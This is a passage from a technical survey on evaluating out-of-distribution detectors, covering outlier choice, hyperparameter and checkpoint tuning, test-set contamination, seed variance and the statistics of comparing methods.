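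The pattern is weaker on ImageNet-200. The training outliers there are ImageNet photographs, as are the images in the SSB-hard test set, where outlier exposure leads VOS by 2.5 points. Its lead is 1.5 points on NINCO, whose images come mostly from other sources, and it trails VOS by 3.7 points on iNaturalist's photographs of plants.

The choice of training outliers matters even when the test set stays the same. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which CIFAR-100 networks were each trained with one of several outlier sets, then tested on Tiny ImageNet, which none of them had trained on. Outliers generated to lie close to the CIFAR-100 classes improved detection most, and images of house numbers improved it least.

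A result for outlier exposure thus depends on both the loss and the outlier images. The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images, the original source of outliers for CIFAR, withdrew it over ethical problems. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses a cleaned subset of 300,000 images instead, and OpenOOD uses TIN-597. Numbers copied from papers of different years may therefore come from detectors trained with different outliers.

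### Giving both families the same images

If only the training-time method sees outliers, its lead over a post-hoc detector includes the benefit of the extra images. One way to remove this advantage is to compare methods that use the same outliers. Wan and colleagues did this with a variant of outlier exposure. The original loss trains the network to predict equal probabilities for all classes on each outlier, and the variant replaces that target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. On CIFAR-100, this change raised far-OOD AUROC from 81.41 to 86.04 and left near-OOD AUROC unchanged. Because both methods used the same outliers, the improvement must come from the loss.

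The other way is to let the post-hoc detector use the outliers too. It can't learn new features from them, but a researcher can use them to pick the best of 20 scores, set a clipping level or weight several scores in a combination. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) uses TIN-597 and ImageNet-800 in this way, as stand-ins for unknown OOD inputs when assessing combinations of scores. A post-hoc baseline tuned on the outliers shows how much of the benefit requires retraining. (For large pretrained models, the accounting is harder, because pretraining may already have included images of the OOD classes.)

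### Retuning a score after the network changes

Scores need retuning for each network partly because many settings depend on the scale of the activations. With a ceiling of 2, ReAct clips only the 9 among the four features used earlier to illustrate it, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 9. If a new loss made every feature five times smaller, the largest would be 1.8, so the ceiling would never apply and ReAct would give the same result as the plain energy score. If the loss made the features five times larger, the ceiling would clip three of the four and remove most of the information in them.

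Setting the ceiling at a percentile of the ID features adjusts for their scale, but not for changes in the shape of their distribution. On an ordinary network, the top 10% of activations may be mostly noise that OOD inputs can trigger, while after outlier training the top 10% may carry the signal that separates ID from OOD.

Most published default settings come from ordinary networks, so applying them unchanged to a retrained network favours the ordinary one. The size of this disadvantage is uncertain. After outlier exposure, ReAct fell far behind MSP in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 grid. In Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, however, it was within half a point of the energy score on near-OOD inputs and slightly ahead on far-OOD ones, at 84.36 against 84.10. The two studies differ in datasets, outliers and tuning, but the second shows that ReAct doesn't always fail after outlier training.

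The same results show how much pairing a training-time method with one fixed scoring function can hurt its performance. OpenOOD scores outlier exposure with MSP, and this combination trails the best post-hoc detector on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. With energy or ReAct, outlier exposure would lead by more than a point. A fair search therefore tries the same settings, on the same validation images, for every network in the comparison.

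### Tuning without OOD validation images

Tuning a detector on validation images from the same source as the test images makes it look better than it will be in use. Early papers often did this. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) does so in one comparison, with 1,000 validation images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets, but uses separate validation outliers in others. Tuning on images from the test source gives the detector a different setting for each test set, which is impossible in deployment because nobody knows which kind of OOD input will come next.

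OpenOOD's disjoint classes reduce this problem, but the choice of tuning images still matters. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several post-hoc detectors on different OOD sets from the benchmark and found that the ranking of the detectors could change. They then compared three ways to tune without any real OOD images:

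- Use images of random noise as the OOD examples.
- Use ID images with a small adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that raises the classifier's loss.
- Hold out some of the ID classes, train a network on the rest, and treat the held-out classes as OOD. Repeat with other random choices of classes, then use the setting with the best average AUROC on the full network.

Tuning on random noise was the riskiest choice. KNN has only one setting, k, and measures the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, but on ImageNet-1K its AUROC for iNaturalist images was 63.8 after tuning on noise, 86.4 after tuning on perturbed images and 86.0 after tuning on held-out classes. On CIFAR-10, however, the tuning method changed KNN's AUROC by less than 0.1 points on every test set. Holding out classes helped most with detectors that have three or seven settings, which can overfit to noise.

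Mondal and colleagues also compared the held-out-class method with OpenOOD's own tuning for five detectors and called the results generally comparable. In their results for the two ImageNet benchmarks, holding out classes gave the higher AUROC in eight of ten near-OOD cases, though the average difference was close to zero. OpenOOD's tuning gave the higher AUROC in all ten far-OOD cases, by 1.7 points on average. Part of this advantage may come from a shared source, because OpenOOD tunes on images from OpenImage-O, which is also in its far-OOD test group. Held-out ID classes also resemble near-OOD inputs more than far-OOD ones, which would produce the same pattern.

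Holding out classes requires extra training, which should count toward the budget. Mondal and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 50 random splits of CIFAR-10. The tuned score still runs on a frozen network, but choosing its setting took far more training than a ten-epoch fine-tune. Every post-hoc score can use the same 50 networks, whereas a training-time method would need a new set for each candidate setting. Searching over the 12 energy margins mentioned earlier would therefore take 600 runs.

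It takes less work to compare only methods that need no tuning. MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score at a temperature of 1 have no settings to choose. A training-time method can use values fixed beforehand on another dataset, provided that any post-hoc score with settings does the same.

### Choosing the checkpoint on test results

Training changes the network every epoch, and OOD results can rise and fall between epochs even when accuracy is stable. If a researcher computes the test AUROC after each epoch and reports the highest, that score partly reflects luck and partly how well the chosen checkpoint fits those particular test sets. This problem is hard to spot in a paper because the checkpoint is often chosen inside the training code.

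*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) presents an early method that trains on unlabelled images from the OOD test sets, after setting aside 1,000 from each source for tuning and early stopping. With one CIFAR-100 network, it reports an AUROC of 99.8% on cropped scene photographs. In OpenOOD, where the method trains on TIN-597 without using the test images, its far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 74.72, three points below MSP's. The networks and test sets also differ, so the change in training data may not explain the whole drop. The original setup is legitimate for a user who already has a large pool of unlabelled inputs to sort, but its results shouldn't be compared with those of a detector that must score each new input by itself.

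The best measurement of checkpoint selection comes from another field, graph-level anomaly detection, in which a detector trains on normal graphs, such as molecules, and has to flag unusual ones. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) examined the UB-GOLD benchmark and found that its shared code kept the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, a rule that the benchmark's paper doesn't mention. Eight of 14 other code bases also used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters.

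Lu and Yan applied several rules for choosing a checkpoint to the same training runs. Choosing with test labels raised AUROC over the final checkpoint by an average of 5.12 points across 12 detectors and nine datasets (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24). Choosing with held-out normal graphs, which requires no anomaly labels, raised it by only about one point.

To see how much of the gain was real, they split the test graphs of eight datasets in half. A checkpoint chosen on one half beat the final one by 2.86 points on the other half, so some checkpoints really were better. Choosing and reporting on the same half added another 3.64 points, or 56% of the total, which would not carry over to new graphs. When they shuffled the test labels so that no checkpoint could truly predict them, the best checkpoint still beat the final one by 3.80 points.

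These numbers probably overstate the role of luck in image benchmarks, which have larger test sets. For a score with no ability to tell ID from OOD, the standard error of AUROC with $n$ ID inputs and $m$ OOD inputs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}}$$

With 100 inputs of each kind, this is 4.1 percentage points, and with 9,000 of each it is 0.4. But the gain from real differences between checkpoints doesn't shrink as the test set grows. It may be larger in OOD detection, because the gap over the final checkpoint grew to 9.84 points when Lu and Yan took the normal and anomalous graphs from different datasets, the arrangement most like an OOD benchmark.

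The study includes a contrast similar to the one between post-hoc and training-time detectors, though it doesn't compare those directly. One of its baselines combines simple statistics of each graph and has no checkpoints to choose from, so its AUROC is 62.1 under every selection rule. A trained detector called CVTGAD leads it by 14.0 points when the checkpoint is chosen using test labels, by 8.9 with the final checkpoint, and by 4.4 with default hyperparameters and a checkpoint chosen on normal graphs. Selection on test data could inflate a training-time method's lead over a post-hoc score on a finished network in the same way.

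OpenOOD uses its validation images to choose checkpoints, which avoids the worst of this problem but still relies on OOD data. A stricter rule is to use the last epoch, or the one with the best ID validation accuracy, for every network in the comparison. If researchers can choose a training-time method's epoch by OOD performance, they should be able to do the same for the ordinary network used for the post-hoc scores.

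### ID objects in the OOD test sets

Careful data splits don't help if the test labels are wrong. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of those from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants. Some of these objects were there because a supposedly OOD class overlapped with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Others were incidental, such as oranges behind a flying fox.

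A detector that correctly recognises these objects loses points for it. If a share $p$ of the OOD images is really ID, and the detector scores them like any other ID image, half of the comparisons involving them go against it. An AUROC of $A$ percent on the true OOD images then appears as

$$(1-p)A + 50p$$

For SSB-hard, $p$ is 0.416, so a perfect detector would get about 79%, and a five-point difference between two detectors would shrink to 2.9 points. The formula is approximate, because small or partly hidden objects usually get lower scores than typical ID images. But SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K, so it may hide real differences between the families in that average.

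Contamination can also favour the weaker network. Bitterwolf and colleagues show an image that is labelled OOD but contains oranges, an ID class. A vision transformer recognises the oranges and accepts the image, which counts as an error. A ResNet-50 misses them and predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so it flags the image as OOD, which counts as correct. A training recipe that improves recognition can therefore appear to harm OOD detection. When the researchers removed the ID images from their Places sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by about 20 points with MSP and 26 with the Mahalanobis distance, so the contaminated set had understated the difference between the two scores.

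Bitterwolf and colleagues built the hand-checked NINCO set to avoid these errors. Labels can also be wrong on the ID side. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) identified 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark that counted one class as OOD in the test but left its images in the data used to fit the detector. This error reversed the scores, so the detector rated the OOD class as more familiar than the others. An AUROC well below 50% is therefore a reason to check the data before blaming the method.

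## Repeating training runs and judging differences against seed variance

Two networks trained on the same images with the same recipe still give different AUROCs if their random seeds differ. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it determines the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random crops and flips. Seed variance is the resulting spread in AUROC between otherwise identical runs. A lead for either post-hoc or training-time detectors means little unless it is larger than seed variance could easily produce.

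### Four sources of spread

| Source | What changes | Which detectors it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Initial weights, image order and augmentation of the starting network | All |
| Fine-tuning seed | Image order, augmentation and choice of outliers during fine-tuning | Training-time methods that fine-tune |
| The detector's own randomness | Random weights or random sampling inside the score | A few post-hoc detectors |
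| Test sample | Which ID and OOD images happen to be in the test sets | All |

If the sources act independently, their variances add. Suppose a team trains $p$ starting networks, fine-tunes each one $f$ times, and fits the detector $d$ times to each result, always using the same test images. The variance of the average AUROC is then

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{p} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ft}}^2}{pf} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{det}}^2}{pfd} + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2$$

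Only more starting networks reduce the first term, and no amount of retraining reduces the last. (Changing the recipe adds further variation, which Krumpl and colleagues measured across their 56 recipes.)

In image benchmarks, the choice of test images usually adds little variance to the results. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, drew 10,000 OOD images at random from larger collections, repeated this 100 times, and computed seven scores on each draw. The standard deviation of AUROC never exceeded 0.27 points. They kept the ID images fixed, so the full sampling error is somewhat larger.

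The detector's randomness tends to matter less than the classifier's. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, built a post-hoc detector that trains a small extra network on the classifier's features and compares it with an untrained copy. They ran it with five seeds on each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers and reported standard deviations of 0.53 points due to the classifier and 0.05 due to the detector.

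That tenfold ratio is probably too high, because the two figures measure different things. The 0.53 is a typical spread on a single test set, while the 0.05 is the spread of an average over six test sets and three classifiers, and averaging reduces spread. Based on the paper's other figures, the six-set average varies between classifiers by at most about 0.31. If the detector's randomness is independent across classifiers, its spread on one classifier would be about 0.09. The classifier still matters more, but by a factor of about three.

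Generative models show a similar pattern. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and found that retraining changed its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from one trained network did. An error bar based only on repeated sampling from one network therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### Frozen checkpoints and nested seeds

The energy score is deterministic, so applying it five times to one frozen checkpoint and one set of test images gives the same AUROC each time, with a standard deviation of zero. This shows only that the calculation is repeatable, and a new network trained with the same recipe could give a quite different result. A table that lists 88.0 ± 0.0 for a post-hoc detector and 89.0 ± 0.3 for a fine-tuned network makes the first number look more certain than the second, when nobody has measured how much the first varies between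 training runs.

Fine-tuning one checkpoint several times has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the pretraining seed contributes a standard deviation of 1.0 point and the fine-tuning seed 0.3. Five fine-tunings of one checkpoint will show a spread of about 0.3, which suggests a standard error of 0.13 for their average. But if another team repeated the whole experiment from a new starting network, the average would vary with a standard deviation of

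$$\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.3^2/5} \approx 1.01$$

The reported error is too small by a factor of more than seven. Fine-tuning five different checkpoints once each takes the same amount of fine-tuning and lowers the true standard error to 0.47, but it requires training four more checkpoints.

Studies often vary the seeds only for later stages of training because this takes less compute. *TRACE* (2026), which detects unsafe text as a language model writes it, reports an AUROC of 0.9753 ± 0.0009 over three seeds on one dataset. All three runs reused one learned representation, and the paper states that the figures don't cover variation across the full pipeline. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds to find a "noise floor" for its comparisons, and found that training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance that the usual error bar measures. Its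 seeds changed the added weights and the data order but not the pretrained model, so the noise floor is too low for comparisons across different starting models.

The narrower measurement, which leaves out the spread between starting networks, is right for some users, such as a hospital that will fine-tune the one network it owns. That spread matters when a paper recommends a method to everyone.

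### Ten seeds, one recipe

Szyc and colleagues made the most detailed study of seeds in OOD detection. They trained a ResNet (mostly the 152-layer version) on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network, MobileNet, on CIFAR-100, ten times each, changing only the seed. They repeated this with ten random splits of the ID images into training and test sets. They also fine-tuned the text encoder BERT with eight seeds on three classes of news stories, holding out science and technology stories as OOD. The table gives the mean AUROC and standard deviation for four of their seven scores.

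| Experiment | KNN | Mahalanobis | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 10 seeds | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 84.35 ± 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 10 seeds | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 87.74 ± 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers, 10 seeds | 65.20 ± 7.63 | 70.52 ± 7.08 | 78.11 ± 4.21 | 82.47 ± 4.60 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 10 splits | 86.66 ± 3.13 | 86.79 ± 1.96 | 87.02 ± 2.04 | 86.27 ± 2.74 |
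| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, 10 splits | 62.10 ± 1.52 | 55.78 ± 2.49 | 81.43 ± 7.79 | 82.14 ± 6.81 |
| News stories, BERT, 8 seeds | 79.21 ± 5.21 | 78.09 ± 2.57 | 71.06 ± 11.79 | 72.56 ± 7.54 |

Classification accuracy varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for both image networks and 0.11 for BERT. Yet KNN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, had a range of 50.02 points, and checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this. Since AUROC can't exceed 100, at least one of the ten networks must have scored below 50, which is worse than chance. KNN was the best of the seven scores with some seeds and the worst with others.

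The results at a strict threshold are just as unstable. In their supplement, Szyc and colleagues report that KNN correctly rejected an average of 19.3% of the house numbers when it accepted 95% of ID images. The standard deviation was 19.2 points, about as large as the average.

The choice of final epoch also changed the results. The team saved the image networks after every epoch and stopped training once the training loss had gone ten epochs without falling. Late in training, accuracy and AUROC against the other CIFAR dataset were steady, but AUROC against house numbers kept rising and falling enough to change the ranking of the scores. Such a stopping rule can end each run at a different epoch, which would add to the differences between seeds.

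Finding a good epoch on one seed and reusing it on others doesn't solve this. Lu and Yan tried it with detectors of unusual graphs. For two of them, SIGNET and GOOD-D, the epoch that tested best on one seed did worse on another seed than the final checkpoint.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that scores such as KNN and Mahalanobis are unstable because they depend on the whole distribution of features, which is hard to estimate from 5,000 images per class in about 2,000 dimensions. A classifier, by contrast, only has to get the boundaries between classes right. This explanation fits the ResNet results well but not the rest of the table. With BERT, MSP was the least stable of the seven scores, and when the CIFAR-100 split changed, MSP and maximum logit varied four to five times as much as KNN did. No score is stable on every network, so the spread has to be measured by repeatedly training the network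 being evaluated.

### Why OpenOOD's spread is so much smaller

In OpenOOD, KNN's AUROC on CIFAR-10's near-OOD inputs is 90.64, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. That result averages two test sets, neither of which contains house numbers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14.89. Canevaro and colleagues list OpenOOD's results by test set, which allows a closer comparison.

| | Szyc and colleagues | OpenOOD |
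|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet, mostly 152 layers | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 92.73% | 95.06% |
| End of training | Ten epochs without a lower training loss | 100 epochs, checkpoint chosen on validation images |
| Runs | 10 | 3 |
| KNN against CIFAR-100 | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 89.73 ± 0.14 |
| KNN against house numbers | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 92.67 ± 0.30 |

The standard deviation differs by a factor of about 50 on the same pair of datasets, so the choice of test set doesn't explain the gap. Chance variation from having only three runs doesn't explain it either. If results are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 0.30 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 1.9, while 14.89 from ten runs is compatible with one from about 10 to 27.

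The remaining possible cause is the training. The deeper ResNet produces feature vectors four times as long as ResNet-18's, was less accurate, and was trained with a different stopping rule. Other results from Szyc and colleagues suggest that the extreme spread is specific to one configuration. In their experiment with random splits, the ResNet reached 94.41% accuracy and KNN's standard deviation on house numbers fell to 3.13. They also trained three other versions of ResNet once each, and KNN's AUROC on house numbers was between 88.9 and 93.6 for all three, close to OpenOOD's value. Nobody has varied depth, accuracy and stopping rule separately, so the cause is still unknown. Training ResNet-18 with early stopping and ResNet-152 for a fixed 100 epochs, with ten seeds each, would narrow it down.

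Some results in OpenOOD are also unstable. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the AUROC of ASH on house numbers has a standard deviation of 6.41. For OpenGAN, a post-hoc detector that trains a small adversarial network, the standard deviation on far-OOD inputs is 15.51.

Averaging over test sets can hide some of the variance between seeds. For ASH, the standard deviation falls from 6.41 on house numbers to 2.58 for the average of the four far-OOD sets. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 0.10 on one dataset to 0.05 averaged over three, for a probe that estimates a language model's uncertainty from its internal activity. A user who meets only one kind of OOD input still gets the spread for that kind. Averaging also doesn't always reduce the spread. KNN's standard deviations on the two near-OOD sets are 0.14 and 0.26, and the standard deviation of its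 average result over both sets is still 0.20, presumably because a network that does well on one set does well on the other.

### How often would the same method win again?

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) used brute force to estimate how far to trust a ranking, which a standard deviation doesn't show directly. They simulated open-set recognition by randomly splitting a dataset's classes into ID and OOD, and trained a ResNet-18 on each split. Papers using this design usually average results over up to five splits.

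The team compared five detectors: MSP, temperature scaling, ODIN, OpenMax (which adds an "other" class to the classifier's outputs) and Monte Carlo dropout (which averages predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network). They ran 1,000 simulations per detector on each of four image datasets, which took about 113 hours on two A100 GPUs. They then drew five results per detector from this pool and noted which detector had the highest average, repeating this process 10,000 times.

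Five runs were too few to identify the best method reliably, because no method won nearly every draw. ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling and OpenMax each had a substantial chance of coming first. On Tiny ImageNet, all five methods won more than 15% of the time when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve with OOD as the positive class, so a researcher could have published any of them as the best without doing anything wrong.

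Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many simulations a statistical test needed to detect a difference in AUROC between two methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairs across all the datasets, and for several pairs even 1,000 were too few.

These results combine two kinds of variation, because each simulation changes both the classes and the training seed. To compare the two, the team trained 100 networks on each of five fixed splits of a handwritten-digit dataset. MSP's AUROC varied considerably both within and between splits. OpenOOD fixes its classes, so its comparisons should be more stable than these. The five detectors also performed fairly similarly, which made picking the wrong winner more likely.

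### Two tests on OpenOOD's figures

With the means and standard deviations from Zhang and colleagues, a reader can test individual differences between the two families. For two methods with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n_1$ and $n_2$ separate runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

Welch's t-test divides the difference by this standard error and compares the result with a cut-off that depends on the number of runs.

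On CIFAR-10's near-OOD inputs, LogitNorm scores 92.33 ± 0.08 and KNN on ordinary networks scores 90.64 ± 0.20. The difference of 1.69 points is nearly 14 times its standard error of about 0.12. With so few runs, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level is about 3.5 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, so seed variance is still very unlikely to explain the difference. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 2.1 points.

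The maximum logit's 0.12-point lead over VOS on CIFAR-100's near-OOD inputs is much less secure. The two scored 81.05 ± 0.07 and 80.93 ± 0.29, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.17. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to show which detector is better. It doesn't show that they are equal either, since one could be ahead of the other by half a point in either direction.

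(Both calculations assume that the published standard deviations divide by $n-1$. If they divide by $n$, the standard errors are 22% larger and neither conclusion changes.)

Three runs are a weak basis for such tests because they give a poor estimate of the spread. As with KNN above, the true standard deviation could be half the observed one or six times as large. This affected the results of Canevaro and colleagues, who bolded every method that Welch's test couldn't separate from the best. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, they bolded both their own detector, which scored 97.39, and OpenGAN, which scored 52.81, barely above chance. OpenGAN's standard deviation over three runs was 27.60, so the test could not rule out a tie.

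The ImageNet-1K results come from single runs, so they have no standard deviations of their own. A rough substitute is to use those from ImageNet-200. On near-OOD inputs, ASH leads RotPred by 1.65 points on ImageNet-1K, and their standard deviations on ImageNet-200 are 0.19 and 0.20. With one run each, that lead is about six standard errors. On far-OOD inputs, ASH leads CIDER by 3.56 points, but CIDER's standard deviation on ImageNet-200 is 1.68, so the lead is only about two standard errors. This is a guess, because the network and training differ between the two benchmarks, but it suggests that the near-OOD lead is more likely to hold up in repeated runs than the far-OOD one, even though it is less than half the size.

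### Choosing the contestants first

The t-test also assumes that someone chose the two methods before seeing the results. KNN entered the first comparison because it had the highest average of 20 post-hoc detectors on the same three networks. Its average therefore probably includes some good luck, which shrinks LogitNorm's measured lead and makes that lead more convincing. When researchers instead pick the best variant of their own method and test it against a fixed baseline, the luck favours their method.

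OpenOOD's 20 post-hoc detectors and ten training-time methods without outlier data form 200 pairs. If there were no real differences, about ten pairs would still appear significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides this threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00025. LogitNorm's lead over KNN has a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference) of about 0.002, so it would not be significant after correction. The correction is too strict here because many of the pairs are near-duplicates, but it shows that three runs provide little evidence for a difference picked from so many comparisons.

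Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, applied this correction to 20 variants of a loss for fine-tuning language models, with five seeds each. The best variant solved 53.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 49.8% for the original loss. Its p-value was 0.013, which passes on its own but fails the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The only variant that differed significantly was 11.5 points worse. (According to the paper, 12 of the 20 variants ended all five runs with identical losses, which is hard to square with the spread in their accuracies, so the p-values deserve some caution.)

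A simpler remedy is to choose the best method from each family using one set of runs, then compare the two on new seeds. This requires only one test and excludes any lucky runs that helped a method get chosen.

### How many runs to plan for

The number of runs depends on the spread $\sigma$ and on the smallest difference $\delta$ worth detecting. With $n$ runs per arm (the group of runs for one method), the difference between two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. It counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

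$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm to detect 1 point | Runs per arm to detect 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 | 392 | 1,568 |
| 14.89 | 3,477 | 13,906 |

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, so it slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. A careful researcher would plan five or six runs where it gives four, which is practical on CIFAR. At $\sigma$ = 5, doing enough runs is impractical, and it is better to find out why they differ so much. If a few networks fail badly and the others agree, as may have happened with KNN in the ten-seed experiment, a user learns more from the share of failed runs than from the average.

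The formula also helps in judging a finding of "no difference". Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. According to the formula, that requires 25 runs per arm, and five runs can reliably detect only effects of at least about 1.8 standard deviations. This is about four points for the original loss, which has a standard deviation of 2.27 points. Most of the 20 variants could therefore be a point or two better or worse than the original without the study detecting it.

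### Pairing by starting checkpoint

Fine-tuning comparisons can often get by with far fewer runs. If a researcher fine-tunes the same checkpoint once with the new method and once as a plain fine-tuning control, both results share whatever was good or bad about that checkpoint. Taking the difference within each pair removes the shared part. These AUROCs are invented:

| Starting checkpoint | Plain fine-tuning control | New method | Difference |
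|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 87.8 | 88.8 | 1.0 |

An unpaired test uses the spread in each column, about three points, and gives a standard error of 1.9, so the one-point difference looks like noise. The paired test uses only the last column, which has a standard deviation of 0.53. The standard error is therefore $0.53/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.24$, and the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

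If the two arms have the same standard deviation and their results have correlation $\rho$ across checkpoints, pairing multiplies the number of runs the formula requires by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the requirement from 392 runs per arm to about 40.

Two post-hoc scores computed on the same networks are already paired, but published tables usually discard the pairing by reporting a separate spread for each score. In the ten-seed experiment on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the energy score averaged 87.77 and the maximum logit 87.74, each with a standard deviation of 0.42. An unpaired test would not detect this difference. However, Szyc and colleagues also report ranks, which show that energy came first and the maximum logit second on all ten networks. If the two scores were equally likely to lead on each network, one of them would lead on all ten in about one of every 500 experiments.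 The difference is therefore almost certainly real, but at 0.03 points it is too small to matter.

Pairing runs by seed may help little when methods train from scratch. Both arms start with the same weights and see the images in the same order, but their different losses soon make the networks diverge, so their results may be only weakly correlated. Repeated fine-tunings of one checkpoint also don't count as extra pairs. With five checkpoints and four fine-tunings per arm from each, the researcher should average the four within each arm and analyse the five differences. Treating the fine-tunings as 20 independent pairs would repeat the error described earlier for nested seeds. Most work on ImageNet-1K starts from a single public ResNet-50, so even a perfectly paired experiment there supports conclusions about that checkpoint only.

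### Checking that the seed really changed

All of these calculations assume that different seeds produce different runs, which was not true at first in Li's study. One model had an accuracy of exactly 51.18% with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456. This happened because the PyTorch component that shuffles training data for jobs that may run on several processors uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another number, and Li's code never did. Training also started from a pretrained model, so there were no new random weights to vary between runs, and every update was byte-for-byte identical.

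After fixing the code, Li retrained five of the algorithms with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but that model's accuracy was now 49.08% ± 0.61, about two points below the value that three "independent" runs had all produced. For a larger model, two seeds gave 16.45% and 12.43%. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs before taking the square root. The usual estimate, which divides by one less than the number of runs, is 2.84.

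OOD fine-tuning is open to the same error, since it too starts from a finished checkpoint and often adds no new weights. A standard deviation of exactly zero is normal for a post-hoc score on one network, but for a training-time method it is a warning sign of this error. A partial failure is harder to spot because if the seed affects the ID images but not the outlier images, the runs will still differ, though by less than they should. Small rounding differences between GPU runs can also produce a non-zero spread even when no seed has changed.

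The checks take minutes. A researcher can print the file names in the first few batches of ID images and of outliers, and confirm that both lists change with the seed. For networks trained from scratch, the initial weights should also change. Running one seed twice should reproduce the same batches and nearly the same result, which shows that the seed controls the randomness. Comparing the final weights of two runs with different seeds can catch problems the other checks missed.

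## How far results depend on the training recipe and classifier accuracy

Changing the training recipe usually changes a detector's AUROC much more than changing the seed does. Yet developers tend to test a new score on a single recipe, most often the original one for ResNet-50. The recipe also affects how accurately a network classifies ID images, so a training-time method may detect OOD inputs better only because it produces a more accurate classifier.

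### 56 recipes and 21 scores

Krumpl and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of recipes, using 56 public ResNet-50 checkpoints, all trained on ImageNet. Of these, 22 used data augmentation and 15 used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Ten came from newer recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy, and seven from contrastive or self-supervised learning. The other two were the original baseline and a network whose filters stayed random.

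The team ran 21 post-hoc scores on every checkpoint, using eight OOD test sets in four categories. The near and far sets come from OpenOOD. The "extreme" sets contain handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the "synthetic" images imitate problems such as sensor failure. The researchers retuned the adjustable scores for each network on validation images, so outdated settings can't explain why a score fails on an unusual network. They tried six clipping levels for ReAct and five values of $k$ for KNN.

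Krumpl and colleagues then used an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in AUROC among the factors and their combinations. Their supplement gives these shares:

| Source of variation | Share of AUROC variance |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Interaction of recipe and score | 21.05% |
| Recipe | 9.69% |
| Score | 7.08% |
| Interaction of score and OOD category | 5.30% |
| Interaction of recipe and OOD category | 3.39% |
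| Interaction of all three | 8.66% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

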